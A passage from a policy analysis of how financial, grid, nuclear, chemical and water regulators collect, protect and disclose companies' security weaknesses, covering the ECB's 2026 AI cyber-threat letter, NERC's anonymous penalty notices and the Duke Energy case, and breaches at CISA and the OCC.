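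On 7 July the board's chair, Claudia Buch, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. There are 110 of them, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Buch warned that new AI models shorten the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. Each bank had to send its supervisory team an action plan by 31 October, with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines.

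The most urgent measures were faster large-scale patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, with priority for internet-facing systems. For the longer term, the plans had to cover strengthening internal defences, replacing outdated technology, recovering from attacks and sharing information between banks. An annex suggested specific actions, such as dividing networks into segments and rehearsing an attack that exploits several unknown flaws at once.

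The ECB did not ask for a list of open vulnerabilities. A bank could meet its request at about level 2, by describing the types of control it would strengthen and by when. A plan that named each outdated system and its replacement date would reach level 3. CBEST has rules on redaction and code names, but the ECB's letter contains no instructions on leaving out technical detail. Banks presumably have secure ways to send documents to their supervisors, but once all the plans had arrived, the ECB would hold the security priorities of the euro area's largest banks in one set of files.

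Buch also told banks to address without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found through on-site inspections, targeted reviews and a 2024 stress test of cyber resilience. She warned that unresolved weaknesses could become more serious as the threat grew. Banks and supervisors therefore have good reason to revisit repair dates they agreed in 2024, when attackers had weaker tools.

The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to allow time for this work. It also offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Evidently, some of the people who carry out repairs also work on reporting. The earlier break-even calculation doesn't include the delay this could cause to repairs. If writing a report delayed the repair of the bank's server by five days, a report that would otherwise have saved 30 days would save only 25.

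### What followed the letter

In August the EU's three financial supervisory authorities issued a joint statement on how firms should adapt their DORA controls to AI-driven threats. Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI* reports that the authorities wanted firms to set up governance for AI-assisted incidents "without delay". Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by mid-October the Bank of England and the ECB were also pressing banks for better recovery plans.

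Buch promised in her letter that the ECB would compare the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks. She did not promise to publish those conclusions, so outsiders may never learn how good the plans were.

The ECB did publish the results of its yearly review of banks in November. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor supervisory scores for nearly three-quarters. The review appeared less than three weeks after the deadline for the plans, so it can hardly show whether they worked. The 92% figure puts some pressure on the industry but helps attackers very little, because it covers almost every bank and so doesn't help them choose a target.

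Reuters' *EZB* (2026) also reports from the same review that the ECB imposed new qualitative measures, meaning demands other than extra capital, on 78 banks in 2026. The number of new measures fell by about half from the previous year, although Buch insisted that banks must fix open findings. The fall is harder to interpret because the measures cover all kinds of risk, and it could reflect either fewer problems or more lenient supervision.

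Few of these weaknesses seem to have led to serious attacks so far. According to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), the ECB found that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Most of the malicious incidents had little impact. If the daily chance of exploitation is low, the earlier calculation gives supervisors more reason to guard their files. However, the figures include only incidents that the banks noticed, and the ECB said in its letter that it expects attacks to speed up.

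### The dispute over US examiners

In May, Pape (2026) noted in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that US supervisors had set no formal expectations on AI and cyber risk. The ECB's July order nonetheless applied to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026). These groups therefore had to give the ECB a plan for their European business before any US supervisor had formally asked for an equivalent one.

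In October Anand and colleagues reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern how a bank uses AI, whereas the ECB's letter is mainly about whether a bank can fix its weaknesses before someone else's AI finds them.

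Recent policies at the US federal banking agencies made it harder for examiners to issue supervisory criticism, the findings they tell a bank to correct, and to escalate it when the bank does not respond. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on the agencies to scrap these policies. She warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

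There is a reasonable case for limiting what examiners criticise, because criticising every minor flaw can draw a bank's staff away from the serious ones. The ECB accepted a similar point when it postponed its questionnaire. A high bar for criticism is harder to defend for security weaknesses, since even a flaw in a minor system can matter, as APRA pointed out in 2018. The practical effect of the US policies depends on whether examiners can still demand a repair date for a weakness that has not yet caused any loss.

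If they cannot, a US bank examiner who learns of the faulty reset page may have less power to get it fixed. The agency's files would still contain a record of the flaw, which is a concern because intruders have stolen email from US bank supervisors. Swire's 2001 objection to confidential reporting would then apply to bank supervision too.

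## The North American power grid and US nuclear plants

Power companies in North America must deal with a regulator when they break a security rule, which is a narrower duty than reporting every serious weakness. For about ten years the regulators published an account of each violation but left out the company's name. In 2019 their staff proposed publishing the name and leaving out the account, and in 2020 the regulators decided to publish neither. A different agency regulates security at US nuclear plants, and it publishes the plant's name and very little else.

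### Standards, self-reports and mitigation plans

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body funded by the industry, writes and enforces the security rules for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them. These rules, called the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, have applied in the United States since 2008. According to the law firm Willkie (2019), they cover staff and training, physical and digital security, incident reporting, response planning, and the identification of critical computer systems.

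NERC's regional bodies audit the companies, but a company that discovers its own violation can report it without waiting for an audit, which usually counts in its favour. It then submits a mitigation plan that gives the cause, the repair and the completion date. If the work will take more than three months, the plan needs milestones no more than three months apart. The company certifies that it has finished the work, and the regional body checks that it has.

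If the violation leads to a fine, NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC. The fine takes effect on the 31st day after the filing unless the company asks for a review or FERC decides to hold one. Lesser violations go through lighter procedures, some with no fine. Under the lightest, the compliance exception, the company fixes and records a minimal-risk violation without formal enforcement.

This process takes a long time. In May 2019, NERC (2019) filed a redacted notice about a minimal-risk violation involving contractors' background checks. The company had completed its mitigation plan by February 2018, 15 months earlier.

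### The 35-day patching rule

CIP-007, the standard on the security of individual systems, allows a company to leave a weakness unpatched if it has a plan to reduce the risk. Requirement R2 covers patches for the more important control systems. At least once every 35 days, a company must check which newly released security patches apply to its systems. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it must install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing one. The plan sets out how the company will reduce the risk from the flaw and by when. The company must carry out the plan on time unless its own senior manager for CIP, or that manager's delegate, approves an extension.

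These steps come from version 6 of the standard, which took effect in 2016. At its March 2026 meeting, FERC (2026) dealt with a package of standards for virtualised systems, in which one physical computer runs several virtual ones. The package includes a successor to version 6, but companies normally have a long transition before they must comply with a new version, so version 6 probably still applies to most of them.

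Suppose a power company runs the same file-transfer product as the bank, on a server that R2 covers. The company finished its last check for patches on 28 February, and the vendor releases a patch for the password-reset page on 1 March. The company has until 4 April to complete its next check and until 9 May to install the patch, so it can leave the flaw unpatched for 69 days after the release without a violation. Under the daily rates assumed in the earlier example, the chance that someone exploits the flaw in that time is about 6.7% at 0.1% a day and about 75% at 2% a day. The higher rate may be more realistic once a patch is out, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

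The page can also stay unpatched much longer. Installing a patch may mean restarting a control system that the operators cannot spare, so the company might plan to block outside connections to the page as a compensating measure and set the patch's due date for a scheduled shutdown in October. The company keeps this plan in its own files, where an auditor may read it later, and R2 does not require it to send the plan to anyone. An Australian bank with the same repair date would probably have to notify APRA within 10 business days.

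If the company reaches 10 May with neither a patch nor a plan, it has a violation to report. The violation leads to a second mitigation plan, which the regional body has to accept and verify. NERC therefore learns of missed steps, but may not learn of a flaw that has stayed open for a year under a valid plan. R2 does not cover a zero-day until the vendor releases a patch, although another CIP standard requires periodic vulnerability assessments.

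This design lowers the roadmap risk by keeping many open weaknesses out of the regulators' files, but it also leaves the company in charge of its own due dates. A power company's own manager can approve a change to a due date, whereas a British bank needs its regulator's agreement to change a date in the remediation plan that follows a CBEST test.

### Penalty notices without names

NERC filed its first notices of penalty under the CIP standards on 6 July 2010. In the public versions, it called each violator an "unidentified registered entity". According to FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), NERC named only one violator in nine years, the Southwestern Power Administration. The agency had argued that FERC could not fine a federal body, so the case would have been hard to understand without its name.

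NERC asked FERC to treat violators' names as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), a legal category for details that could help someone plan an attack on the energy system. A 2015 law, the FAST Act, exempts CEII from freedom-of-information requests. FERC withholds material as soon as a company or NERC claims it is CEII, and rules on the claim only when it has a reason to, such as a request from an outsider. The first request for a violator's name came in 2018, so FERC's staff went eight years without ruling on any of NERC's claims.

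A CEII designation lasts for up to five years unless FERC renews it. Even after that, the material stays non-public until an official decides to remove the protection. NERC seems to have expected most of the sensitive details to lose their value sooner. Its *A-2 Public CIP* (2019), a spreadsheet of smaller penalties, lists protection periods of two years for most categories of detail and three years for one.

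The same spreadsheet lists the standard and requirement that each company violated, the severity, the start and end dates, how the violation was discovered, and when the company finished its repairs. Fuller notices also described the violations and sometimes the systems involved. This is level 2 on the disclosure scale, with some of level 3, but readers could not identify the company. It was protected only if its name stayed secret for as long as the details remained useful.

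### How reporters identified Duke Energy

On 25 January 2019 NERC filed a notice that described 127 security violations by one group of companies between 2015 and 2018. The group had agreed to pay $10 million, a record for such violations. The previous record was $2.7 million, paid by the California utility Pacific Gas & Electric. SecurityWeek described the 765-page public version of the notice as heavily redacted.

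NERC wrote that the violations together had posed a serious risk to the grid, and it blamed a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability". The failures included improper patching and poor handling of laptops and other portable devices, but none had caused a power cut.

One week later, Sobczak and Behr (2019), in *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security*, identified the group as Duke Energy, which supplies more than seven million customers. Several people in the industry told them the name, so they did not have to decode the redacted text. *The Wall Street Journal* also named Duke. NERC declined to confirm the name. Duke's spokesman would not comment on the case, but CIO Dive reports that he argued such disclosures could create physical and cyber risks for the industry.

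According to Sobczak and Behr, the regulators had kept the name secret because Duke might discover more gaps while it overhauled its security program. The reporters decided to publish because their sources said Duke had already improved its defences. Both judgments were about the weaknesses that remained, and outsiders could not check either one. After the article appeared, anyone could read the 765 pages as a description of Duke.

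In *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*, the advocacy group Public Citizen demanded that FERC make NERC officially disclose the utility's name. Public Citizen was one of 15 parties, including three industry associations, that asked to intervene in the case. In an August notice, FERC (2019) let the penalty stand and rejected all 15 motions because its rules allow outsiders to intervene only if the violator appeals or FERC opens a review, and Duke had not appealed. The notice still called Duke an unidentified registered entity, seven months after the press had named it.

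### The 2019 proposal to publish names

Two days before that decision, the staffs of FERC and NERC had proposed a new format for the notices in a joint white paper. Each notice would have a public cover letter with the violator's name, the standard it had violated and the penalty amount. A confidential attachment would hold everything else, including the specific requirement violated. NERC would file the notice only after the company had finished its repairs. The format would apply to future cases, including lesser violations that carried no fine. NERC could still ask FERC to withhold a name in unusual circumstances.

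If our power company had missed its patching deadline, the public would have learned, after the repair was complete, that it had violated CIP-007. That standard also covers open network ports, malicious software, security logs and passwords, so a reader could not tell that the problem was a patch. This is a little less than level 2, because the category is broad and the only indication of severity is the size of the fine.

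FERC explains that the staff worried about the existing format because an employee or contractor could reveal a company's name, or a reader could deduce it from small details in the text. Either would link the company to a detailed description of its failings, as had just happened to Duke. Redacting each notice line by line also left room for mistakes. The proposal would make the name public and withhold the details, so a leaked name would matter much less.

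The staff conceded that named companies might face more phishing and scanning of their systems, but did not think a cover letter would help anyone plan an informed attack. FERC's commissioners were at least partly sympathetic. In his statement on the Duke case, Richard Glick welcomed the proposal and argued that companies with "numerous and significant violations" should face publicity as an additional deterrent. The Department of Energy (2019) also generally supported the new format.

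### What a name gives an attacker

Well before the dispute, FERC warned in a 2006 order that even identifying a company with a vulnerable system could let an attacker focus on that company. The order was mainly about actual cyber incidents, and FERC expected to need secrecy only in limited situations.

Michael Mabee, a retired soldier who researches grid security as a volunteer, sued FERC for the names. In *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), he answers that attackers already have a better list, NERC's public registry of all 1,744 registered companies and bodies on the grid, with the function of each. An attacker who wanted to hit a power producer could choose one from the registry and read about its plants on the producer's website.

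An attacker can use the registry to see which companies matter, but a list of violators may also show which ones are easier to break into. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker could break into one in 20 of the registered companies, but one in ten of those with a recent penalty. He would need about 20 attempts on average if he picked companies at random from the registry, and about ten if he picked from the penalty list. But penalized companies could also be harder to break into, since one that has just spent two years repairing its security under supervision may be better protected than one that no auditor has visited lately.

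All the violations in Mabee's case were at least five years old and, according to NERC, fixed. He therefore also argues that either naming the companies is harmless or the regulators misled the public about the repairs. This argument is persuasive for an old flaw in one system, but weaker for a company with a record of poor management, which may have similar flaws elsewhere. FERC's staff also had to consider what a name would add to the details already published.

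One of the notices that Mabee discusses describes a repair that could itself reveal a weakness. A company had failed to remove access promptly when employees left or changed jobs. As part of the repair, it began to match its badge records to its personnel records twice a day instead of once. A reader who knew the company's name could infer that a dismissed employee's badge might still work for up to about half a day, unless another control stopped it. That information would have been of some use to an attacker in 2010. By September 2019, when FERC gave Mabee the name, it was nine years old and concerned an outdated version of the standard.

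### Accountability and self-reporting

The argument for publishing violators' names is that it gives companies a stronger incentive to comply. Duke's record penalty was about $79,000 per violation, or less than $1.50 per customer, and a fine of that size may matter less to a large company than months of bad publicity. Mabee adds that companies have several times asked to recover penalties through electricity bills, so customers could pay for a violation without knowing about it.

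Without names, outsiders also cannot tell whether the same company keeps having the same problem. The Duke notice grouped one company's violations together, but readers cannot connect separate notices from different years. FERC and NERC can, but Mabee clearly does not want to rely on those two bodies alone. He believes that a regulator funded by the industry is failing, and he has filed complaints about its physical and cyber security standards.

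The secrecy also covered violations unrelated to computers. Mabee identifies four notices in which a company had violated both a CIP standard and the standard on keeping trees away from power lines. Because NERC put both violations in one filing, the public could not learn who had failed to trim the trees. Separate filings would have made this public without revealing anything about computer security.

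Secure the Grid Coalition's *Regulatory Mutiny*, a hostile account by campaigners who wanted the names released, reports that three industry associations warned FERC that companies might reconsider reporting their own violations. The coalition called the warning a threat. It is also a fairly ordinary prediction about how companies behave when admitting a violation leads to bad press, and it resembles the Tech Accord's worry that researchers would bring fewer flaws to vendors.

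If the prediction is right, naming violators could leave NERC knowing about fewer violations. A company that stays silent takes a risk, because an auditor may find the violation later and NERC can then impose a larger fine for not reporting it. It is not known how many companies would take that risk. FERC could have tested a compromise, such as naming only companies with serious or repeated violations, which is close to what Glick emphasised. Most self-reports of minor lapses would then have stayed anonymous.

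### The 2020 reversal

Public officials and several security experts urged FERC to go further in releasing names. The industry associations argued in joint comments that transparency might have some value for the public but could also help malicious actors. The two staffs accepted the industry's argument in a second white paper, published on 23 September 2020. According to Utility Dive, they concluded from the comments that disclosing information about CIP violations "risks the security" of the grid.

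Since then NERC has submitted the entire notice as CEII, including the name, the standard and the penalty, and has stopped posting redacted versions on its website. The public therefore lost both the anonymous details available since 2010 and the names it would have received under the first white paper. For our power company, the published disclosure fell below level 0, because nobody outside the process would learn of the violation.

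The staff could have kept the cover letter and removed only the company's name. Readers would then have seen how often companies violated each standard and how large the fines were. FERC does publish yearly lessons from its own audits without naming companies, much as the Bank of England does with its pooled test results. These lessons help other companies improve, but they do not show how NERC treats violators.

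More violations also moved into the lighter procedures. *Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2021) quotes NERC's October 2021 statement that compliance exceptions had become its main way of handling minimal-risk issues. Mabee sees this as NERC giving up on enforcement. It could equally be a sensible way to save staff time for serious cases, and because the filings are closed to the public, outsiders cannot tell which is true.

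The reversal reduced the chance that someone would infer a target from published material. It did not reduce the risk of theft, because FERC, NERC and the regional bodies still hold the full descriptions. FERC's filing system holds both public and non-public documents, and the secrecy of the non-public ones now depends on the security of that system and on everyone with access to it.

### The lawsuit over old names

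Neither white paper applied to requests for names in existing notices. Mabee made three such requests between December 2018 and August 2019, covering 253 FERC case files. By November 2019, FERC was processing fewer than two files a month. At that rate, it would have needed about 11 years to finish. Mabee sued that month, and in January 2020 the court ordered FERC to process at least 10 to 15 files a month.

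FERC decided case by case whether to release a company's name. In a letter about the first request, FERC (2019) said it would consider the nature of the violation, whether the repair was complete, what the public and non-public notices contained, and how useful the name would be to an attacker. It might release a name if the company had violated an administrative rule that no longer existed. NERC (2019) objected to the release of each notice covered by the second request except one, which concerned a company that had left NERC's registry.

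By January 2025 FERC had given Mabee 141 names and refused 1,349, so it had released about 9%. He argued that FERC's decisions were inconsistent, and he had a good example. On the same day in 2010, NERC had filed notices about two companies that violated the same standard on staff access and training, and it reported that both had fixed the problem. FERC named one company, whose case involved badge records, in 2019. In 2021 it refused to name the other, which had improved its training and its paperwork for background checks. Based on the published descriptions, the notice about the unnamed company looks less useful to an attacker than the notice about the named one.

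FERC relied on two exemptions from the freedom-of-information law, one for CEII and one for law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. Mabee replied that FERC's own 2016 rule does not treat a facility's name alone as CEII, and that its regulations require a notice of penalty to include the violator's name. But another FERC regulation keeps the outcome of a case non-public where disclosure would jeopardise the grid. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether disclosing a name alone could jeopardise the grid.

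FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) asked the court to rule for the agency without a trial, and Mabee asked it to rule for him. Both motions were still pending in January 2025, more than five years after he sued. Mabee complained that FERC had offered only conjecture about the danger, but his side also relied largely on opinion, in the form of declarations from security experts. Neither side based its argument on data showing that attacks on companies changed after their names became public.

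### What the public learns about nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear power plants and inspects their security itself. Its inspectors look at guards, barriers and alarms, and at the digital systems a plant needs for safety, security and emergency response. At least once every three years, they observe a force-on-force exercise at each plant, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and simulate destroying the equipment that keeps the reactor safe.

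The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, from green for the least significant through white and yellow to red. For an ordinary safety finding, the public can read the inspection report and see the colour. For a security finding, the NRC publishes only a cover letter, which identifies the plant and states whether inspectors found a weakness and whether it was more serious than green. The letter does not give the exact colour of a finding above green or describe the weakness, so readers cannot tell whether the problem was a broken fence or a badly protected computer.

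The plant must also correct the weakness or put a compensating measure in place before the NRC discloses the weakness. If a fence alarm fails, for example, the plant can post a guard there until it replaces the alarm. A software flaw may be harder to compensate for so quickly, although the plant could disconnect the affected system or restrict access to it.

Suppose the password-reset page belonged to a nuclear plant and an inspector rated the flaw as more serious than green. The plant would have to shut off the page or protect it in some other way. The public would learn from the public letter that the plant had at least one security finding above green. The NRC would know which server was affected and what the plant had done about it, so it would have level 3 detail while the public had level 1.

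If the permanent repair takes six months, an attacker can still learn from the letter that the plant may be relying on a temporary measure, though not where. The measure could also fail during that time, because extra guards get tired and staff may reopen a blocked connection they need. The NRC's approach therefore depends on inspectors checking the temporary protection as well as the final repair.

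### The yearly report to Congress

A 2005 law requires the NRC to report to Congress each year on its force-on-force exercises and on what the plants did to correct any problems. The NRC produces a classified version and a public one. The public version also covers the wider security inspection program. It gives the number of inspections and findings across all plants, separates the least serious findings from the rest, and summarises the exercises, including any in which the mock attackers destroyed a complete set of vital equipment. It does not link these results to named plants.

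Congress and the public can use the totals to see whether serious findings are becoming more common, although an increase may only reflect more thorough inspections. The totals alone give an attacker very little help, because they don't show which of the more than 50 US nuclear power sites had the findings.

Readers could learn more by combining the totals with the cover letters. Suppose the yearly report counted one finding above green and showed that it came from a force-on-force exercise. If only one plant had received a letter with such a finding that year, a reader could work out which plant had done badly against the mock attackers. Even then, the delay in reporting provides some safety, because the report comes out months after the exercise, by which time the plant should have fixed the problem or at least protected against it.

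### The two designs compared

| Publication | Company or plant named? | What the public sees | Disclosure level | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid notices, 2010 to 2020 | Almost never | Standard, penalty, dates, redacted account of violation and repair | 2, with some of 3 | Usually after repair |
| Grid proposal, 2019 | Yes | Standard and penalty | Slightly below 2 | After repair |
| Grid notices since September 2020 | No | Nothing | None | Never |
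| Nuclear cover letter | Yes | Whether a finding exists and whether it exceeds green | 1 | After repair or a compensating measure |
| Nuclear report to Congress | No | Totals for inspections, findings and exercises | 1, across all plants | Yearly |

The 2019 grid proposal was fairly close to the nuclear design. It would have revealed slightly more, because it included the standard the company violated, but only after the full repair. If the concern is giving attackers a roadmap, it is hard to see why the NRC's letters are acceptable and the proposed grid letters were not. An attack on a nuclear plant could have consequences at least as severe as an attack on the grid, and the NRC publishes its letters while some plants still rely on temporary protection.

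Practical differences might justify more caution on the grid. The NRC deals with a small number of heavily guarded sites, and its inspectors can insist on a compensating measure right away. NERC's registry includes 1,744 organizations with very different resources, and its regional bodies often learn of a violation long after it began. Naming a nuclear plant also gives an attacker less help in choosing a target, because every plant is already well known and well defended. Naming a small power company could draw attention it would otherwise have escaped.

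These differences are a stronger argument for withholding some names than for withholding everything. NERC could publish yearly totals by standard and severity, as the NRC does for its findings, without identifying any company. It could also release names after a fixed period, perhaps the two or three years listed in its spreadsheet. Companies would know in advance that the secrecy would end, which would preserve some of the deterrent Glick wanted.

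## Breaches of regulators' own files, and the option of holding less

Keeping names and details out of public notices does not protect them from an intruder who gets into the regulator's own systems. Two US agencies had to disclose such intrusions in 2024 and 2025. One kept security plans for chemical sites, and the other supervises national banks. The regulator of US water utilities avoids much of this risk because a 2018 law ended its collection of the sensitive documents, and it now accepts a signed statement that they exist.

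### The chemical-security portal

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal networks, also ran a security program for sites that held dangerous chemicals. The sites sent their documents through an online portal, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder attacked the portal between 23 and 26 January 2024. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands from outside, on a remote-access device made by Ivanti and used it several times over two days.

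The portal held much of what a physical attacker would want to know. A first survey gave a site's address and listed its chemicals, how much it held and how it stored them. A vulnerability assessment described the site's physical and digital protections, their locations, and possible gaps such as poor training. A site security plan covered locks, fences, alarms and computer controls, and explained how the site had dealt with the weaknesses in its assessment. For many sites, these documents probably amounted to level 3 disclosure.

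CISA found no evidence that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or copied anything from the portal. CISA had encrypted all the files with AES-256, a strong standard cipher, and the intruder's type of access did not expose the keys. So it is fairly likely that nobody stole the plans. But CISA could not rule out theft, and it warned every participant whose documents the intruder might have reached.

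CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline immediately. Reporters revealed the attack in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, and CISA then confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. CISA (2024) did not write to the facilities until 20 June, 146 days after discovering the intrusion. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* calls this the agency's first official disclosure. If the intruder had read a site's plan, he would have had almost five months before CISA gave the site a reason to change its cameras or locks.

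CISA's letter covers documents that facilities submitted between June 2007 and July 2023, so the oldest were more than 16 years old at the time of the intrusion. A software flaw from 2007 is usually useless to an attacker by now, but storage tanks and gates stay in the same place. Old files are therefore more dangerous in a program that covers physical security than in one that covers only software.

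Holding little data also caused CISA a problem. The program had checked employees and visitors for links to terrorism, but CISA had no authority to collect their contact details, so it could not warn them itself. It had to ask the facilities to pass on the warning or send it the addresses.

### Twenty-one months in a bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the agency about unusual activity in its email system. The next day, the OCC confirmed that an intruder was responsible, and it disabled the account the intruder was using. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that this was a service account, which is used by software rather than a person, and that its administrator-level powers let the intruder open staff mailboxes.

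*Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) describes the scale of the breach, citing a draft letter to Congress and two people familiar with it. The intruders had access to the email of about 103 regulators, including senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. They could read roughly 150,000 messages over about 21 months, starting in May 2023. It was not clear who they were.

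Encrypting stored files, as CISA did, would probably not have stopped the intruders. A mail system normally decrypts a message for any account with permission to open it, and the account they used had that permission.

The OCC first told the public on 26 February, reporting that a "limited number" of email accounts were involved and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector, although it had not finished reading the stolen messages. On 8 April the OCC (2025) told Congress of a major incident involving highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings. His wording suggests that the agency may have had unfixed security findings of its own.

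The letter to the banks followed on 14 April, 61 days after the OCC confirmed the intrusion. By then the agency knew which messages the intruder had accessed but was still working out what they contained. It confirmed that they included supervisory information from banks and promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to it.

It is less certain whether the messages described open security weaknesses. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, report that banks regularly give the OCC vulnerability assessments and reports on their cyber defences. As of mid-April, the OCC had not told banks whether the stolen emails included such material. Some bank officials feared that they did, and that the intruders now knew where the banks' networks were weak. It is well established that supervisory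 information was stolen, but not that anyone used it to attack a bank.

The earlier break-even example assumed a leak on the first day. That would have been about right for a bank that emailed a finding to one of the affected mailboxes in 2024, though it seems pessimistic for a file in an archive.

### Banks stop sending

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues. Sagalow (2025) adds Bank of America, citing media reports. Citigroup, which was under tighter oversight than its peers because of an OCC order, did not restrict its sharing. The OCC's examiners inside the banks could still see what they needed. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, sympathised with the banks' concerns but called their decision a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine them.

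A supervisor that loses files can thus also receive fewer new ones, at least for a while. If our bank had found its faulty password-reset page that April, it might have waited for an examiner to visit rather than send a report. Sagalow mentions paper and flash drives as alternatives, which her sources considered less efficient. Encrypted sharing platforms were another option, safer than email and less tedious than paper.

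In June 2025, SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and three other trade groups wrote to the Treasury secretary to complain that some examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive data through the existing channels while OCC headquarters was investigating the breach (SIFMA, 2025). The groups also pointed out that banks must report serious computer incidents to the OCC within 36 hours, but federal agencies only have to notify affected companies "as expeditiously as practicable". They proposed a 72-hour limit for agencies.

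The groups wanted regulators to delete the highly sensitive information in their files, including penetration test results and specific control weaknesses. Firms would keep such data on their own systems and let examiners read it there. The groups also have an interest in regulators holding less information about their members. In their letter, they asked for the same protection for acquisition plans and earnings previews, information that would help a rival or a trader more than someone trying to break into a network.

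### Why legal secrecy does not stop theft

Most of what the intruders could read at the OCC was probably confidential supervisory information. In US banking, this broadly means anything an agency obtains or produces when it supervises a bank, such as examination reports, ratings and documents from the bank. Agency staff may not release it freely, a bank generally needs permission to pass it on, and the public normally cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. The chemical-security files had a similar legal category, chemical-terrorism vulnerability information, which only authorised users could handle.

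These rules influence people who have something to lose by breaking them. An examiner who leaks a report could lose his job, and an agency that publishes one by mistake may have to answer to Congress. An intruder has already broken the law by entering the system, so another prohibition is unlikely to deter him, particularly if he works for a foreign government. Placing a file in a legal category also does not encrypt it or limit how many mailboxes hold a copy.

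Confidentiality rules also need controls inside the agency. SIFMA's letter summarises a 2025 report by the inspector general of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US regulator, that followed a 2023 breach at the bureau. The inspector general found that the bureau did not properly limit staff access to confidential supervisory information in its main supervision system. The bureau also lacked a defined process for telling companies about breaches of their information, so they would have had no reliable way to learn that the legally protected information had been exposed.

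SIFMA and the other groups suggested that the agencies' most experienced cyber examiners review the agencies' own systems. This seems sensible and fairly cheap. An examiner who would criticise a bank for poorly monitoring an administrator account could raise the same problem at the OCC.

### Water utilities: from copies to certificates

In 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, Congress required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its vulnerabilities and send a copy of the assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which planned to review it. According to an EPA page from the period, the smallest systems covered had until June 2004 to send theirs. The law made the agency responsible for protecting the assessments while it held them.

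Under Section 2013 of America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a utility no longer sends the EPA a copy of its assessment, but certifies that it has carried out one that complies with the law. Within six months of finishing the assessment, it must also certify that it has an emergency response plan that uses the results (U.S. Code, 2023). The EPA asks utilities not to send the documents, and to keep them in a secure place for at least five years. In 2019, about 15 years after the last deadline for sending the old assessments, the EPA explained how utilities could ask for them back.

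This is level 0 disclosure. A thief who broke into the EPA's files would learn only that a utility had signed a form. He could still steal the assessment from the utility, and a small utility may protect it poorly. But the old law also required the utility to have its own copy, so removing the EPA's copy leaves one fewer place to steal it from. A thief can also no longer get thousands of assessments in a single theft. In April 2024 the EPA emailed roughly 9,930 systems that had to certify in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle* (2024).

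The EPA gave up a good deal by no longer collecting the assessments. Under the 2002 law, its staff could read an assessment, notice that it ignored the computers controlling the pumps, and tell the utility to do it again. They could also compare utilities and find weaknesses that many shared. Now a utility submits the same certificate whether its assessment was careful or hasty. Quality could vary widely because the agency does not prescribe any standard or method for the work, according to EPA's *America's Water Infrastructure Act*.

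Experience elsewhere suggests that self-assessment misses a lot. The Australian firms without clear criteria for reporting weaknesses could sincerely have declared themselves compliant before APRA's auditors checked.

Banks were also dissatisfied with attestations when they received them from a regulator. After the email breach, the OCC gave banks independent attestations for some of its systems. In their letter, the trade groups argued that regulators should not force banks to reconnect fully until the banks had met their own internal standards for doing so. They also wanted more openness about how regulators protect data. A regulator could likewise reasonably want more than an attestation before it trusts a utility's defences.

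Inspections could restore some of the lost knowledge, because utilities must keep their assessments for five years and an inspector should still find them on site. Suppose the EPA picked 200 of the 9,930 utilities at random each year and read their assessments. If half were inadequate, the agency could estimate the national share of inadequate assessments to within about seven percentage points. But each utility would have only about a 10% chance of a visit over five years, so sampling would put little pressure on any one of them to fix a particular weakness.

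### Reading documents at the bank

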